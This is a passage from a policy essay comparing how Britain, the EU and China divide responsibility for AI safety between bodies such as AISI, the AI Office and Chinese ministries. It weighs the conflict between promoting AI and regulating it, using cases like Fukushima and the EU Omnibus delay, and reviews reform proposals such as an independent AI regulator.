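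Dividing the work also makes a government less dependent on one minister. Andrew McDonald of Politico, quoted by The Week, called Narayan the government's "highest-profile (only?) AI-understander". If Narayan left, AISI might have to explain its next warning to someone who had never worked on AI. Burnham has promised to take personal charge, but his interest in AI is recent.

The case for several owners is strongest for assessment, where one team may spot another's error. It is much weaker for the decision to restrict a dangerous model, which somebody has to make quickly. A government can therefore let several bodies assess models and give one of them the final decision on restrictions.

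### Promoting AI while guarding against it

DSIT's press release of 14 February 2025, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced both AISI's new name and an agreement between the British government and Anthropic to help grow the economy. DSIT, AISI's parent department, was therefore seeking economic help from a company whose models AISI tested. The agreement gave DSIT a reason to avoid a public quarrel with Anthropic, though this does not show that it influenced any test.

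Growth and security have since moved closer together, as AISI and the AI Taskforce now share an office at the centre of government. Narayan told Byrne that the safety and security of the British people was the government's "overriding priority". The government is right to put safety and security first, but that promise is harder to keep when a valuable investment is at stake.

In the EU, the AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission directorate that also manages funding for European AI research and computing. The Office has units for innovation and for research in AI and robotics, as well as units for safety and compliance. The directorate could pay for a European developer's research and later have to investigate the same company's model.

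China's industry ministry, MIIT, writes many of the standards for the technology sector it is meant to expand. In early November 2026 the country's economic planning body, the NDRC, announced that it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers, according to Ding and Anderson. An economic planner can make safety part of a project from the start, but it also has growth targets to meet.

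The best-known warning about having one body both promote and regulate a technology comes from Japan's nuclear industry. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, the country's nuclear safety agency was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear energy. A parliamentary inquiry blamed the accident partly on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, and Japan created a separate regulator in 2012. No comparable AI disaster has happened, but officials who promote AI face a similar temptation to discount risks, since a new product's benefits are visible immediately and its harms may never occur.

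### Decisions in which one aim gave way

The EU's 2026 Omnibus delayed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as tools that sort job applications, by more than a year. Christoph explains that the Commission's original proposal made the delay depend on whether technical standards were ready. That concern was reasonable, because companies would have struggled to follow unfinished standards. But the final law set fixed dates, so companies can wait even if the standards are ready early.

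By delaying rules for many AI products, the EU put businesses' convenience ahead of protecting people whom a faulty system might wrongly reject for a job. The delay had much less effect on frontier risks, because the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, including the most capable ones, still began on time.

Britain's plan for an AI safety law has stalled. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* reports that the government, before it renamed AISI, agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to give the institute a statutory basis. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, a junior minister under Kyle, answered a written question about whether AISI would get statutory powers. She began by calling AI "the defining opportunity of our generation", then repeated that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use.

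Hansen argues in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI* that the government abandoned its promise of binding rules in favour of a "Regulating for Growth" Bill. The timing fits his explanation, and a witness quoted by UK Parliament similarly complained that ministers had published ambitious plans for using AI but done little about its risks. But neither shows that ministers dropped the safety bill to promote growth. They may also have lacked parliamentary time or failed to agree on what the law should cover.

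At the 2026 Labour conference, Narayan gave a different reason for not legislating. He claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary energy and data centres and its copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

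John Buyers of the law firm CMS replied that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the material's owners, but that is not a ban on training. The photo agency Getty Images also had to drop its claim over Stability AI's training of a model, because it accepted that there was no evidence the training took place in Britain. Even if Narayan were right, the law would not protect Britain from a model trained in California.

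China's 2023 rules on generative AI show how the number of owners can affect the balance between promotion and protection. The CAC published the first draft alone in April. It would have required providers to guarantee that their training data was accurate, which is almost impossible for data collected from much of the internet. In July, seven bodies, including MIIT and the NDRC, issued a softer version that only required providers to take effective measures to improve their data and no longer covered services not offered to the public.

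The change made the rules more practical but left out models that companies use only internally. Bringing in more ministries had added both expertise and people with an interest in growth.

Three years later, the draft export rules of October 2026 emphasised control more. Charles Li of the security research organisation TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that China was trying to balance "international commercialization and strategic control". This suggests that officials who promote an industry will sometimes restrict it, at least when they see its products as strategic assets.

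Keeping several regulators would not separate promoting AI from guarding against its risks either. Lord Harper, a Conservative peer who opposes a single AI regulator, wants existing regulators to balance AI principles against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament). Each regulator would then make its own compromise, and Parliament would struggle to see how much safety the country had given up overall.

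### The cost of separating them

Defenders of the current arrangements can reply that officials who promote AI often learn things that a separate regulator would not. A company planning a data centre or seeking a government contract has good reasons to talk to ministers about its next model, but it would tell a regulator only what the law required.

Separation can also reduce a safety body's influence. AISI's November letter reached MPs through the prime minister within a day. An independent regulator could publish a similar warning, but it would have to compete for the prime minister's attention.

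Protection can also help growth. When the government announced more money for AISI in October 2026, it argued that Britain would benefit economically from AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand attacks (AFP). This argument is convincing for better cyber defences, which both a growth minister and a security minister would want, but it is much weaker when the safe choice is to delay a profitable model.

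Narayan told developers that month, "if you can’t adequately control the risks, do not release the system", ITPro reported. So a minister who promotes AI was willing to ask for restraint in public. He had no power to enforce it, so nobody knows whether he would have blocked a release that the Taskforce wanted.

The separate regulator that Byrne's committee proposed in November would avoid some of these drawbacks, because AISI could stay close to ministers while the regulator decided whether to stop a release.

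### Proposals for the UK

On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI Bill and a single regulator. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that the country was "unprepared" for AI's consequences. The committee's main complaint was that British law deals mostly with the people who use AI, while regulators cannot test a system before release or stop it from going on sale.

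The new body would test AI systems, approve high-risk uses in advance and order companies to withdraw dangerous products. It could also order remedies for individuals, sparing them an expensive court case. Mondaq reports that the Bill would ban developing AI powerful enough to escape human control.

A new AI regulator would have legal powers and would own risks, such as bias, that currently lack a clear owner. But it might not have enough staff, because it would have to examine everything from recruitment tools to frontier models. If the existing regulators kept their AI work, they and the new regulator might also each assume that the other was dealing with a problem.

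The committee also wants to put AISI on a statutory basis and require developers of powerful models to submit new ones for testing. AISI would no longer need a company's permission to test its models, which would close part of the gap in AISI's powers. However, both AISI and the new regulator would test AI systems. Unless the law said which of them tested each kind of model, the proposal could create the same confusion it is meant to end.

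Lord Chris Holmes' *AI Regulation Report 2* (2025) proposes a bill that would give a central body a different role. Its AI Authority would monitor how well the whole system of regulation works. This could reveal a risk that no one owns, but it would not by itself stop a dangerous model.

Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposes a body with stronger powers, which would bring the existing regulators together, fill gaps and sort out overlaps. This most directly addresses the problem of several owners waiting for one another to act, and it would keep the regulators' knowledge of their own industries. The body would still need frontier specialists, either its own or AISI's, to recognise a dangerous model.

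The Open Rights Group, a privacy campaign group, is more concerned about the conflict between promoting AI and guarding against it. In September 2026 it called for an adequately funded watchdog, independent of government and industry, with the power to block uses of AI, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026). The watchdog would answer to Parliament, so a minister eager for investment could not easily silence it. But it might have less access to secret information than AISI, so it would find biological or cyber threats harder to judge.

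The government replied to the Joint Committee six days after the 14 November deadline and defended the existing regulators. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* criticises the government for making no commitments, and the group has written with other organisations to Burnham and Narayan.

### Proposals for the EU and China

In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to set up the AI Office as an independent EU body with its own legal personality. That office would mainly have coordinated national authorities, and the final AI Act gave stronger powers over models to the Commission instead. Reformers could combine the independence Parliament proposed with the powers the Commission now holds. This would put the supervisor further from the officials who fund European AI and from those who deal with American trade threats.

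An independent supervisor would still not own national security risks, which remain with the member states. Independence could also weaken the supervisor's powers, because EU case law limits how much discretion lawmakers can give an agency. Deciding whether to withdraw a model takes a lot of judgement, so the law would have to define the agency's powers carefully. The agency would also need its own lawyers and technical staff, and the AI Office is already short of people.

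In China, a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led by the legal scholar Zhou Hui published a model AI law in August 2023. The team proposed a national AI office and a "negative list" of higher-risk AI that companies would need a permit to develop or provide. With one office in charge, ministries would be less likely to neglect a risk because each assumed another was handling it. If the list covered frontier models, officials could examine even a model that its developer never planned to release.

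The government has not adopted the proposal. If it did, the new office would need people who could test AI models for the risk of cyber attacks and loss of control. Without them, it would have little basis for refusing permits. The office's position in the government would also matter, because inside the CAC it might continue to put political content first, while inside MIIT or the NDRC it would work alongside the officials responsible for the industry's growth.
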